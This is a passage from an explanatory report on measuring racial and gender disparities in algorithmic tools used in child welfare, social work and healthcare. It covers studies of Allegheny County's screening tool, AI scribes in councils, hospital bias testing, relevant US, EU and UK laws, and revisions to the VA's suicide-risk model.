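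Black families tend to have more contact with public agencies, so screeners who discount old records will reject more high scores for Black children, even if they pay no attention to race. Five screeners said they did consider race, because they believed people report Black families too readily. These explanations are plausible, but the interviews took place three years after the decisions. The researchers had also shown participants figures on racial disparities before asking how they tried to be fair, which may have prompted some of the answers.

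The size of the gap for the tool alone depends partly on the cut-off. A threshold of 15 gave the second-largest gap of those between 10 and 20, although the screeners' gap was smaller than the tool's at every threshold in that range. A more basic limit is that the county never intended to let the tool decide alone. The study gives a good reason not to automate these decisions, but it doesn't show whether screeners do better with the tool than without it.

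The study also can't show whose decisions were right. By its measure, which counted later removals and repeat referrals, the tool alone would have been correct 51.0% of the time and the screeners 46.5%. But the screeners said they weren't trying to predict those events. They asked whether there was food in the fridge, whether a parent was using drugs, and whether the child was safe now.

### Three children and one label

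The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) is an audit of the tool's design by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). Its authors imagine a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The referral concerns the youngest. The county could have presented this family to a screener in several ways:

| Scoring rule | What the screener would see |
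|---|---|
| Each child separately | 5, 10 and 18 |
| The child the referral is about | 5 |
| The highest score in the household | 18 |
| The household label | High risk |

The county uses the household label. The 15-year-old's score of 18 puts the whole family under the high-risk protocol, so the default is to investigate, even though the concern is about a five-year-old with a low score. The screener sees neither the low score nor which child caused the label.

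This choice affects racial groups differently. When the auditors scored each child separately, Black children and other children received most scores at similar rates. But the household label marked 33% of Black households as high risk, compared with 20% of other households.

Larger families are more likely to include a high-scoring child. About 15% of children score 18 to 20, so if siblings' scores were unrelated, 39% of families with three children (1 − 0.85³) would have at least one child in that range. The real share is lower because siblings share much of their history. Family size doesn't explain the racial gap, however, since Black households had higher average scores than other households with the same number of children.

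It is reasonable to look at the whole household. The county already assessed every child on a referral before it had the tool, and the developers' documents describe the choice of "alleged victim" as somewhat arbitrary. A teenager in danger still needs help if the caller mentioned only a younger sibling. These are reasons to consider all three scores, but they don't justify showing the screener only one label.

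The auditors also examined the records used to calculate the scores. Someone in the household had a juvenile probation record in 27% of referrals involving Black households and 9% of others. When the auditors retrained the model without those records, its AUC, which measures how well it ranks children by risk, fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. Among people whose other inputs were identical, scores were up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had a history with public behavioural health services. Parents who pay for private therapy leave no such record. Removing the behavioural health data lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

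These are the audit's most useful findings because they hold under any definition of fairness. The county could have stopped penalising people for using public mental health care and lost almost none of the accuracy it was aiming for.

The 33% and 20% need careful interpretation because they describe the tool's labels, not actual investigations. In Cheng and colleagues' data, supervisors decided against investigating 21% of the children whom the tool had marked for mandatory investigation. The percentages also come from referrals made between 2010 and 2014, scored with a version of the tool that the county was using in 2021. The difference in labels may reflect a difference in danger, and the auditors say they aren't judging whether the tool is fair. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* lists race among the model's inputs, but Rittenhouse and colleagues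 state that the model doesn't use it.

### Before and after the tool

The study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, published in July 2026, is the most thorough attempt to compare the tool with what the county did before. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county. They disclose this, along with their interests in a data analytics company, but readers should keep the conflict of interest in mind when a result depends on the researchers' choices.

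The team used 79,725 neglect referrals from January 2010 to September 2019 and counted a referral as Black if it listed at least one Black child. A simple before-and-after comparison would ask whether the rate of investigation changed in August 2016. The team asked instead whether the gap changed:

Change in gap = (Black rate − white rate) after the tool − (Black rate − white rate) before the tool

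Before the tool was introduced, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral if it involved a Black child, and afterwards this gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among referrals with the same risk score and similar allegations, reporters and children, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and 3.1 points smaller afterwards.

This design removes the effect of anything that changed the rates for Black and white families equally, such as a general rise in workload. It assumes that the two rates would have moved in parallel without the tool. The opioid crisis mainly affected white communities in this period and could have changed the gap, so the team adjusted for drug and alcohol concerns. The team also found no consistent trend in the gap before the tool was introduced. The gap fell sharply in the year of introduction, then partly rebounded. The fall lasted only among referrals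 with scores of 18 to 20, where it averaged 6.0 points, or 65% of the earlier gap. The rule that makes investigation the default covered most of those referrals.

The choice of baseline period also matters. In the unadjusted figures from Rittenhouse and colleagues, which begin in 2010, the rate of investigation fell after the tool's introduction, by 4.0 points for Black referrals and 0.7 points for white referrals. Cheng and colleagues counted children instead of referrals and began in January 2015. In their figures the rate rose, by 9.3 points for Black children and 11.6 points for white children. Both teams found a smaller gap, but a parent would probably care more about whether investigations had become more or less common, and the two sets of figures differ on that.

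For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues also used a difference-in-differences design, which adds a control group. The county investigates all abuse referrals whether or not it uses the tool, so the team used those referrals as the control group to estimate how the racial gap in removals would have changed without the tool.

| Type of referral | Change in the Black–white gap in removals within three months |
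|---|---|
| Neglect (screeners use the tool) | −1.79 points |
| Abuse (county always investigates) | −0.09 points |
| Difference, attributed to the tool | −1.70 points |

The reduction of 1.7 points is 48% of the earlier gap. The design assumes that, without the tool, the gap would have changed by the same amount in both kinds of referral. If the county had trained all its investigators to avoid racial bias in 2016, the training should have affected the gap in both rows, and the subtraction would have removed its effect. Training only the staff who handle neglect would violate the assumption.

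The estimate is also imprecise. It is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 3.5 points to an increase of 0.1. Earlier estimates by the same team were larger. The county's 2024 review quotes a 73% cut in the removal gap, but that figure covered only referrals the county had investigated. The review also quotes an 83% cut in the screening gap at the highest scores, compared with 65% in the published article.

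### Why the studies seem to clash

Each team compared the tool with something different.

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | The tool alone with screeners using it | The tool alone has a much larger racial gap |
| ACLU | The tool's design with other possible designs | Household labels and some records put more Black families at high risk |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Screeners using the tool with earlier practice | The racial gap became smaller |

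A hypothetical county shows how all three results can hold at once. It receives referrals for 100 Black and 100 white families, and the tool gives high scores to 60 of the Black families and 40 of the white ones. Before the county had the tool, its screeners investigated 60% of the Black families who would have scored high and 50% of the white families who would have. With the tool, they investigate 70% of the high-scoring families in both groups. They still investigate 40% of the Black families with lower scores and 35% of the white ones, the same rates as before.

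| Who decides | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 36 + 16 = 52 | 20 + 21 = 41 | 11 |
| Screeners with the tool | 42 + 16 = 58 | 28 + 21 = 49 | 9 |
| The tool alone | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The tool narrows the gap here because it leads screeners to treat high-scoring families alike, whereas white families with high scores had previously been more likely to escape investigation. If the tool made the decisions alone, it would widen the gap, because more Black families have high scores. The ACLU asks whether 60 and 40 are the right numbers, and comparing screeners' decisions before and after the tool was introduced cannot answer that.

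A county deciding whether to keep its tool should give the most weight to the comparison with earlier practice, because removing the tool would mean returning to that practice. Once it has decided to keep the tool, it should look more closely at its design, which it may be able to change to reduce the disparity further.

### Whether a smaller removal gap is fairer

The gap in removals can shrink for good reasons or bad ones:

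| What changes | Effect on the gap | Is it an improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer needless removals of Black children | Shrinks | Yes |
| More Black children left in danger | Shrinks | No |
| More white children taken out of danger | Shrinks | Yes |
| More needless removals of white children | Shrinks | No |

In the unadjusted figures for neglect referrals from 2015 onwards, removals fell by 1.4 points for Black referrals and rose by 0.5 points for white ones. Most of the change was therefore among Black children, and it is important to know whether the county was leaving more of them in danger.

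Rittenhouse and colleagues looked for overlooked children by counting rejected referrals that were followed by a removal within six months. After the tool was introduced, these fell from 3.0% to 2.7% of all Black referrals and from 1.5% to 1.2% of white ones. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also fell, from 24.8% to 20.2% of Black referrals and from 21.7% to 17.8% of white ones. Both results count against the idea that the gap shrank because the county overlooked Black children. They don't show equal treatment, however, because the difference between the groups in missed removals stayed at 1.5 percentage points.

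All these measures rely on the agency's own judgement, so a child whom the county wrongly left at home counts as an error only if the agency later becomes involved and a court orders removal. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that investigators never see the score, so the tool is unlikely to have changed how often they make mistakes. That is a good defence of the comparison over time, but it doesn't make removal a neutral measure of danger. The team cites Michigan research in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

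*Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) used data from 121 counties in eight states and found that agencies confirmed maltreatment about 1% less often after adopting risk scores for investigations. The fall was concentrated among Black and Hispanic children and those at relatively low risk. This result is also ambiguous, because fewer confirmations could mean fewer false accusations or more missed abuse. The smaller gap in Allegheny is encouraging, but researchers need evidence from outside the agency to establish that children are better off.

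### A randomised trial with hospital records

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, found such evidence in hospital records. They ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county, which Allegheny's review identifies as Larimer. Vaithianathan and colleagues also developed this tool, and it too scores the risk of removal within two years from 1 to 20, but it has no default decisions. Teams of about five workers discuss each referral until they agree.

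Between November 2020 and March 2022, a computer randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to have their scores available to workers or hidden. Families who were reported again kept their assignment. Because assignment was random, the study doesn't need to assume parallel trends. Workers who could see a score were free to ignore it, but they wrote it in their notes in at least 73% of cases.

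Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068), but the effect on a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was just significant (p = 0.046). Families didn't seem to be avoiding hospitals, because the total number of visits didn't fall significantly. For about a tenth of the children in the group with scores, a technical problem kept workers from seeing the scores. Those children did no better than the group without scores, which supports the view that seeing the score made the difference.

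The results on race are much weaker, because only about 170 of the children were Black. Among children with below-average risk scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, while teams with the tool investigated both at similar rates. But some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, who may have come from only about ten families, since a referral listed more than two children on average. The differences in hospital harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills traced to a software error and withdrew.

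More surprisingly, the workers didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. The total number of investigations stayed about the same, and a child's score had almost no relationship with the decision, whether or not the team could see the score. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The teams' notes give this some support, since teams seem to have talked more about family structure and recent changes when they had the tool. An auditor who measured only how often workers agreed with the score would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

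*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes another trial, in Northampton County, which had a different result. Supervisors received a risk score while overseeing cases, and the researchers followed 4,752 referrals of children over 14 months. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. In this trial the score steered decisions towards high-risk children, which suggests that its effect depends on when in the process staff see it.

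### How workers use and ignore scores

A fault in the Allegheny tool let researchers test whether screeners follow it blindly. From August 2016 until December 2017, the tool displayed wrong scores for some referrals. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compared the screeners' decisions with both the displayed scores and the correct ones, calculated afterwards. According to the county's review, the decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones.

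The screeners may have noticed when a score looked wrong. Or they may have paid little attention to the scores, and their decisions would still have tracked the correct ones, because those summarise records that the screeners could read for themselves. The second explanation can't be the full explanation, because decisions became more closely aligned with the risk of removal after the tool was introduced. As with AI case notes, though, staff who catch an odd result may still miss a slight, consistent bias.

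*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines workers' reasoning directly, using transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams discussed 207 referrals in these meetings, soon after the county introduced a similar tool. Some teams could see the scores and others couldn't. Those that could were instructed to form an initial view before looking at the score.

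When the score matched their own judgment, the workers took it as confirmation and moved on. They found scores in the middle of the range of little use, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score conflicted with their judgment, they usually explained it away. They rejected one referral with a score of 19 because the family's problems were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. Some of these explanations were sound, since the tool didn't use the current allegation. Others were guesses by workers who admitted that they hadn't read the training materials.

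Only two decisions changed because of a score. In one, the team had planned to reject a report of physical abuse, and a score of 16 led it to take an unexplained injury more seriously. In the other, a score of 20 prompted workers to alert colleagues who were already handling a referral about the same child. The researchers also found no significant relationship between scores and decisions, but the test was weak. Its 95% interval for the odds of an investigation at a score ten points higher runs from 0.4 to 1.8 times the original odds. The workers were still new to the tool and knew that researchers were recording them.

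Both changes were towards more intervention. If this pattern holds generally, using scores will add investigations without preventing any, mostly of families in whichever group has more high scores. Black families in Allegheny would then face more investigations even if screeners responded to every score in the same way. The Larimer trial found no such increase, perhaps because its teams had no default to follow and had limited capacity to investigate more families. In Allegheny, rejecting a high-risk referral requires a supervisor's approval, but investigating a low-risk one requires no special approval. Some screeners there have also told researchers that they felt pressure to go along with the tool.

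## What providers check and what the law requires

Studies like those in Allegheny and Larimer need university researchers and years of linked records. Most providers have neither, and their own checks rarely compare one group of clients with another. Laws could make providers compare outputs between groups, but those that apply in December 2026, or soon will, mostly require notices, paperwork and reasonable care.

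### Councils measure the time saved

The fullest account of practice in social work is the Ada Lovelace Institute's February 2026 study of AI scribes. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the team interviewed 39 social workers, as well as senior staff. But Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, said in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that there were 39 interviews in total, mostly with social workers and the rest with managers and technical experts. The interviews covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland.

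Councils that evaluated an AI scribe mainly counted hours saved, assessments completed, visits per worker and people on waiting lists, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation concerned with legal rights in social care. Some councils also asked staff about their wellbeing or the quality of the records, but they rarely connected the answers to what happened to clients. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* describes a manager who wanted to test whether social workers could go from one home visit a day to two. A social worker in the same article recalled that colleagues were more likely to ask "How much time has it saved you?" than about quality.

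Councils had adopted the tools because they were short of staff and money, and managers had to show a saving, so the focus on time is understandable. Some councils with strong digital teams did run detailed evaluations that involved people with experience of care, while others wanted to but couldn't afford it. Parker adds that councils have no detailed information on how the tools compare on bias or accuracy, so even a council that cares about fairness can't tell which product is fairer. Evaluation is least likely where staff use a general-purpose AI tool that the council never formally piloted.

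Dumfries and Galloway Council, in Scotland, takes checking more seriously than many. Workers must edit every note from Magic Notes before they file it, and first-line managers check that records are personal to the child or family and don't look AI-written. The council trained 1,100 staff, and about 300 were using the tool regularly. Stephen Morgan, its director of social work, told the webinar that staff in the pilot had saved up to nine hours a week on average. After a year of full use, the council plans to repeat an earlier study of how staff spend their time, but neither the checks nor the study compares notes about different groups of people.

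Morgan compared the tool to a Dictaphone with a typist built in, because the council doesn't ask it to analyse anything. The comparison fits the transcript better than the summary, which has to leave things out. Omissions accounted for most of the gender gap that Rickman found in Gemma's summaries.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the government to make councils record their use of AI scribes under its transparency standard for public-sector algorithms. Newcastle City Council has published a record of its use of Magic Notes. These records let clients find out that a tool is in use. They would do more for fairness if councils also had to publish which groups they had compared and what they had found.

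### Why checking each note doesn't reveal a pattern

Social workers accept full responsibility for what the tool writes, and the researchers warn that its mistakes could have professional or legal consequences for them. According to Bruff, the most careful social workers saved no time, while others spent two minutes reading each note. None of them said AI errors were getting into their own records. Some worried about errors in their colleagues' records, though, and at least some of those who are confident in their own are probably wrong.

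A social worker who caught every error in an AI scribe's notes would still struggle to notice a bias. Suppose the scribe leaves an important need out of 15% of women's notes and 10% of men's. A social worker who assesses 20 women and 20 men in a year would find, on average, three such omissions for women and two for men, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
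| Notes with an important omission | 15% | 10% |
| Expected omissions, one worker (20 notes per group) | 3 | 2 |
| Expected omissions, 34 workers (680 notes per group) | 102 | 68 |

A difference of one note wouldn't make anyone suspicious, and there is a 41% probability that, by chance, this worker finds at least as many omissions among the men as among the women. An audit would need about 680 notes per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, according to the sample-size formula from the suicide-risk audits. That is a year's work for 34 such social workers, none of whom sees all the notes.

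Checking also leaves the relative gap in place. If workers catch four out of five omissions for both women and men, 3% of women's notes and 2% of men's still lack something important, so women remain one and a half times as likely to have a faulty record. If workers catch every omission, the final records will look equal, and the only evidence of the bias will be the extra corrections to women's notes, which a council loses if it keeps only the final version.

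Workers also choose when to use the tool. Some told the researchers that they wouldn't use it with people who have paranoia or schizophrenia, because recording could distress them. Many prefer to use it in meetings with other professionals. Some councils ban it from statutory assessments, and others encourage it there. These may be sensible choices, but an audit of AI notes would include few clients with psychosis and couldn't show how well the tool would serve them. These clients may also get less of the time that the tool frees up, and the audit would miss this.

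### Carers' confidence in the check

Meers and colleagues asked the carers in their experiment about eight aspects of fairness besides whether the process had produced enough information. The figures below are the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed.

| The process… | Social worker's own notes | AI summary, reviewed | AI summary, not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| was impartial, with no prejudice | 48.8 | 45.0 | 10.7 |
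| treated the client as a person, not just a case | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| respected privacy and confidentiality | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| gave the client enough control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |

Carers thought the reviewed AI summary was worse for privacy and less personal than a social worker's own notes. The difference between the two on impartiality was not statistically significant. Carers' confidence that the process is unprejudiced therefore seems to depend on the review, which is poorly suited to finding a consistent bias. One carer welcomed the tool because AI "has no bias". Another asked, more usefully, whether the summary would reflect the assessor's bias. A summary can carry over prejudice from the conversation as well as add its own.

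The carers came from an online panel, and only 10% had been through a needs assessment themselves, so their views may differ from those of clients. In their written comments, many wanted the person being assessed to receive the summary and be able to correct it. Clients know what they said, so they might notice if the summary left out a fall. But people who read little English or are severely depressed are less likely to send corrections, so a council that relied on this check could end up with better records for its more confident clients.

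### Hospitals test more, especially the larger ones

Better figures exist for American hospitals. Nong and colleagues, writing in *Health Affairs* in 2025, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. The University of Minnesota, where Nong works, reports that about 65% used predictive models, and that 61% of hospitals had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Tradeoffs (2025) describes the 44% as the share of AI-using hospitals that tested for bias at all.

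That description probably understates how many hospitals tested their models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) used the same survey and its 2024 successor in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, and separated hospitals that had tested all or most of their models from those that had tested only some or a few.

| Hospitals that use predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
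|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested some or a few models for bias | 29% | 17% |

In this table, the 44% is the share that had tested all or most of their models. Another 29% had tested at least a few. So the main change between the two years was that hospitals already doing some testing extended it to more of their models. In 2024, a further 21% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had tested for bias, leaving only about 5% who said it hadn't.

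Bias testing was much more common in hospitals that belong to a larger system than in independent ones. The share that tested all or most models for bias rose from 46% to 62% among system hospitals and from 30% to 31% among independent hospitals. Independent hospitals were much less likely to use predictive AI (37% against 86%), so the gap in testing affects fewer patients than it might seem to. But the gap suggests that testing depends on specialist staff, which small providers usually lack.

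These are also the hospitals' own reports, and only about half of those invited took part in 2024. The survey asked whether hospitals had evaluated models on their own data, and gave checking for equal false positive rates across races as one example of a bias test. A hospital could answer yes after comparing men with women once, and the survey didn't ask which groups hospitals compared, what they found or whether they changed anything.

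The survey covers general, children's and cancer hospitals, but not psychiatric hospitals, community mental health clinics or social service agencies. Small counselling charities are more like independent hospitals than large hospital systems, so 31% may be a better estimate than 57% of how many of them test, and even 31% could be too high.

### The US rule on patient care tools

US law restricts discrimination through health software. A rule published in the Federal Register (2024) implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which applies to health programmes that receive federal money. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* prohibits these programmes from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through such tools. They must also make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools whose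 inputs measure any of these characteristics, and reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. This section was in the code in February 2026, and the part containing it was still in the eCFR, the government's online edition, in July.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), the department's Office for Civil Rights meant the rule to cover tools used for screening, risk prediction, diagnosis, treatment planning and allocating resources. The office also expected hospitals to find out from the developers of certified records software whether a tool used race or another listed characteristic.

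However, the duty to look for risky tools concerns their inputs, while most disparities in this field show up only in the outputs. The cost-based score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied disadvantaged Black patients without using race. If such a score used age, as many medical scores do, the provider would have to identify it, but might then look only for age discrimination. The rule fits language models even less well. A therapy chatbot has no input field for race, but a client may mention it, and it is unclear whether a passing mention counts as an input that "measures" race.

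The general ban on discrimination applies whatever inputs a tool uses, so a provider could break the law with a tool it had no specific duty to identify. The rule doesn't require providers to compare outputs between groups, though that would be the obvious way to detect a violation. It also covers only health programmes, so it normally wouldn't apply to a child-protection hotline.

### Colorado's narrower law

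Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it had much chance to work. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), it drops the earlier law's compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when software materially influences a decision about someone's access to healthcare, public benefits or another listed service. Developers must tell the organisations that use their software about its intended uses, the kinds of data they trained it on, and its known limitations. Those organisations must tell people in advance that they use the software. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the software's role within 30 days. That person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review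 "to the extent commercially reasonable".

For a review to be meaningful under the Act, the reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the software's output. This is a much higher standard than a two-minute read of an AI summary. But like a social worker's check, each review covers only one person's case, so a reviewer could correct every appealed decision and never learn that most of them concerned disabled people. The Act does not require anyone to compare outputs between groups.

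The Act also leaves out many of the tools in this field. It excludes tools used solely to summarise or draft information for human review of administrative processing, which could cover some AI scribes. It also excludes chatbots not intended for such decisions, provided that their terms of use forbid it. Most healthcare providers in Colorado are exempt from its main duties because they fall under the federal health privacy law, although they must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. The child-welfare scores tested in Larimer and Douglas counties may fall outside the Act too, since it concerns access to services and families don't apply for investigations.

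A developer or an organisation that uses its software can still face a claim under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, and complying with the new Act is no defence. Neither can shift that liability by contract, because the Act voids clauses in which a buyer and a developer agree to cover each other's damages for discrimination. A provider therefore has a financial reason to test for disparities, even though the Act doesn't require it.

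The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that a legal challenge by the company xAI could delay it. Davis Polk adds that the start date depends on the state's attorney general finishing the detailed rules in time. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules on 11 August, and its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October.

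### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to requiring an audit. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. Systems that triage emergency patients are also high-risk. A score that determined who received home care would probably count, but an AI scribe might not, because the Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks.

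The Act places most of the duties on the system's developer, which it calls the "provider". The clinic or council that uses the system is the "deployer". Under the 2024 text, developers must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them. Their instructions must also state, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for particular groups. Developers have to measure this performance to report it, so the requirement amounts to a limited output audit, though "when appropriate" gives them room to leave it out. Deployers must monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. Deployers that are public bodies must also assess its likely effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use it.

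None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July according to Cooley (2026), postponed their start from August 2026. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The delay is meant to allow time for technical standards, which developers need in order to know what counts as an adequate bias check.

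European data protection law restricts the use of information about matters such as ethnicity and health, which auditors need to compare groups. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This change may help auditors sooner, though it doesn't require anyone to compare groups.

### The UK's equality duty

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, but its public bodies have a broader duty under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. They must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity in everything they do. The duty also applies to charities and companies when they carry out public functions. It covers a council's use of an AI scribe, and it has no exemption for tools that only summarise.

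The Equality Act doesn't specify any test of software. The Court of Appeal came close to doing so in 2020, in a case about South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but found that the force had breached its duty under the Act by not taking reasonable steps to find out. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. The judges accepted that this might be understandable, but held that the force could not pass its own duty to the manufacturer.

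That reasoning could matter for councils that use Magic Notes, because its maker says the tool passed a bias evaluation but has not published it. A court might expect less of a council, because note-taking is less intrusive than facial recognition on a public street. But a council that knows of Rickman's findings and has neither tested its own tool nor seen the maker's results would have little evidence to give a judge.

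Councils can also face claims for indirect discrimination, which happens when an organisation treats everyone the same but puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. A University of Warwick briefing raises concerns about both indirect discrimination and a lack of reasonable adjustments for disabled people when councils use AI in systems that triage requests for housing and social care. A telephone system that often misunderstood people with speech impairments could be unlawful on both grounds.

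| Law | Who must act | What they must do | Must they compare outputs between groups? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US patient care tools rule | Health programmes with federal funding | Identify tools that use inputs such as race or age, and reduce the risk | No | In the federal code |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and organisations that use their software | Document the tool, notify people, offer correction and human review | No | Due to start 1 January 2027 |
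| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Mainly developers | Examine data for bias, and report performance for groups when appropriate | Partly | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK public sector equality duty | Public bodies and those who carry out public functions | Have due regard to discrimination and equality | Not explicitly, but a court has faulted a police force for failing to check for bias | In force |

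### What a small provider could monitor

Some providers do more than the law requires, and others do less. An American hospital that tests every model for bias does more than the federal rule clearly requires. An English council that has measured only the time its AI scribe saves may not be meeting its equality duty. In both countries, a provider can produce the right documents without learning whether its tool serves some clients worse than others.

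A small provider can't run a trial, but much of what it needs passes through its hands anyway.

| What to monitor | What to record for each group | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of outputs | Important needs missing from the AI draft, or poor chatbot replies | Small samples, and reviewers with different standards |
| Overrides and edits | How often staff reject a score or correct a draft | Staff may distrust the tool more, or check less, for some clients |
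| Complaints | What went wrong and whether AI was involved | People who fear losing a service may not complain |
| Referrals | Who starts, finishes, gets an offer and attends | Groups may differ in what they need |

The sample is the most informative of these and takes the most work. Each month, someone who didn't write the notes could compare 20 randomly chosen AI drafts about women and 20 about men with their transcripts. After ten months the provider would have 200 notes per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between omission rates of 10% and 20%. With 50 notes per group, the gap would have to be much larger, such as 10% against 32%, for the same chance of detection. At 15 minutes a note, the review takes ten hours a month, which a small charity may not have. For some clients the reviewer should also listen to the recording, because a transcript can be wrong. Some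 tools keep transcripts only temporarily, so the provider has to draw its sample before the transcripts are deleted.

Overrides are easy to count if the software saves both the draft and the final version, but they are harder to interpret. If staff correct notes about women twice as often as notes about men, the tool may be omitting more about women, or staff may be reading those notes more carefully. The sample can help decide between these explanations. Screeners in Allegheny rejected high scores more often for Black children than for white children. This reduced the tool's disparity, but a dashboard might have flagged it as staff bias.

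Complaints are too rare to compare as rates, so staff should read each one and ask whether the same fault could affect other clients. A lack of complaints from people who speak little English is weak evidence of fair treatment, especially if the complaints form is in English.

For referrals, the provider should count people from their first contact, so that the figures include those who gave up partway. It could then call a few of them and ask why they stopped.

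A provider with too few clients for any of these counts can still run counterfactual tests on scripted cases. The tests expose no client's data, and the provider can repeat them whenever the vendor updates the software. Several small providers could share one set of scripts and pool the results. Before signing a contract, a provider can also ask the vendor which groups it has tested, how large the differences were, and whether it will repeat the tests after each update.

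## How organisations have responded to disparities

A provider that finds a disparity can fix the tool, limit what staff use it for, or stop using it. Few have published enough about this choice for outsiders to follow what happened. The best-documented cases come from large public bodies, and in several, journalists revealed the problem.

### REACH VET and women veterans

The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024) reports an investigation by the Fuller Project, a non-profit newsroom, into the suicide-risk model of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Documents showed that the model used 61 variables. It gave preference to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but to no group of women. It also left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, both linked to suicide among women veterans. When VA staff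 ask, about one in three women and one in 50 men say they experienced sexual trauma during their service.

Matthew Miller, who runs suicide prevention at the VA, told the reporters that the developers had considered sexual trauma but that it wasn't among the strongest predictors. Even if that is true, leaving it out could put women at a disadvantage. Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) describes how the developers cut their list of variables from 381 to 61 to improve the model's overall predictions. Women are roughly a tenth of the people the VA serves and have a lower suicide rate than men, so they account for few of the deaths in the model's training data. A variable could therefore predict suicide well among women and add almost nothing to overall accuracy, much as the phrase about aches and tiredness did in the invented depression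 data.

The VA declined to give the reporters data on whom the model flagged. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) later examined patients in the top 0.3% of predicted risk, 92.3% of whom were men. That doesn't settle whether the model was unfair, because a model equally sensitive for both sexes would also flag mostly men. Answering that would require comparing the model's sensitivity for women and men, and those figures are missing.

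By October 2024 the VA was revising the model, according to Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024). McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* reports that version 2.0 went into use in June 2025. It includes sexual trauma and partner violence, and *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* adds that it no longer uses race or ethnicity. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the developers drew on records of more than seven million veterans and used 650 predictors. Using that many predictors leaves more room for facts that matter mainly to a small group. Without race in the model, two veterans whose records are otherwise identical get the same score. If their actual risks differ, the score will be less well calibrated, so the VA needs to check the new version by race as well as by sex.

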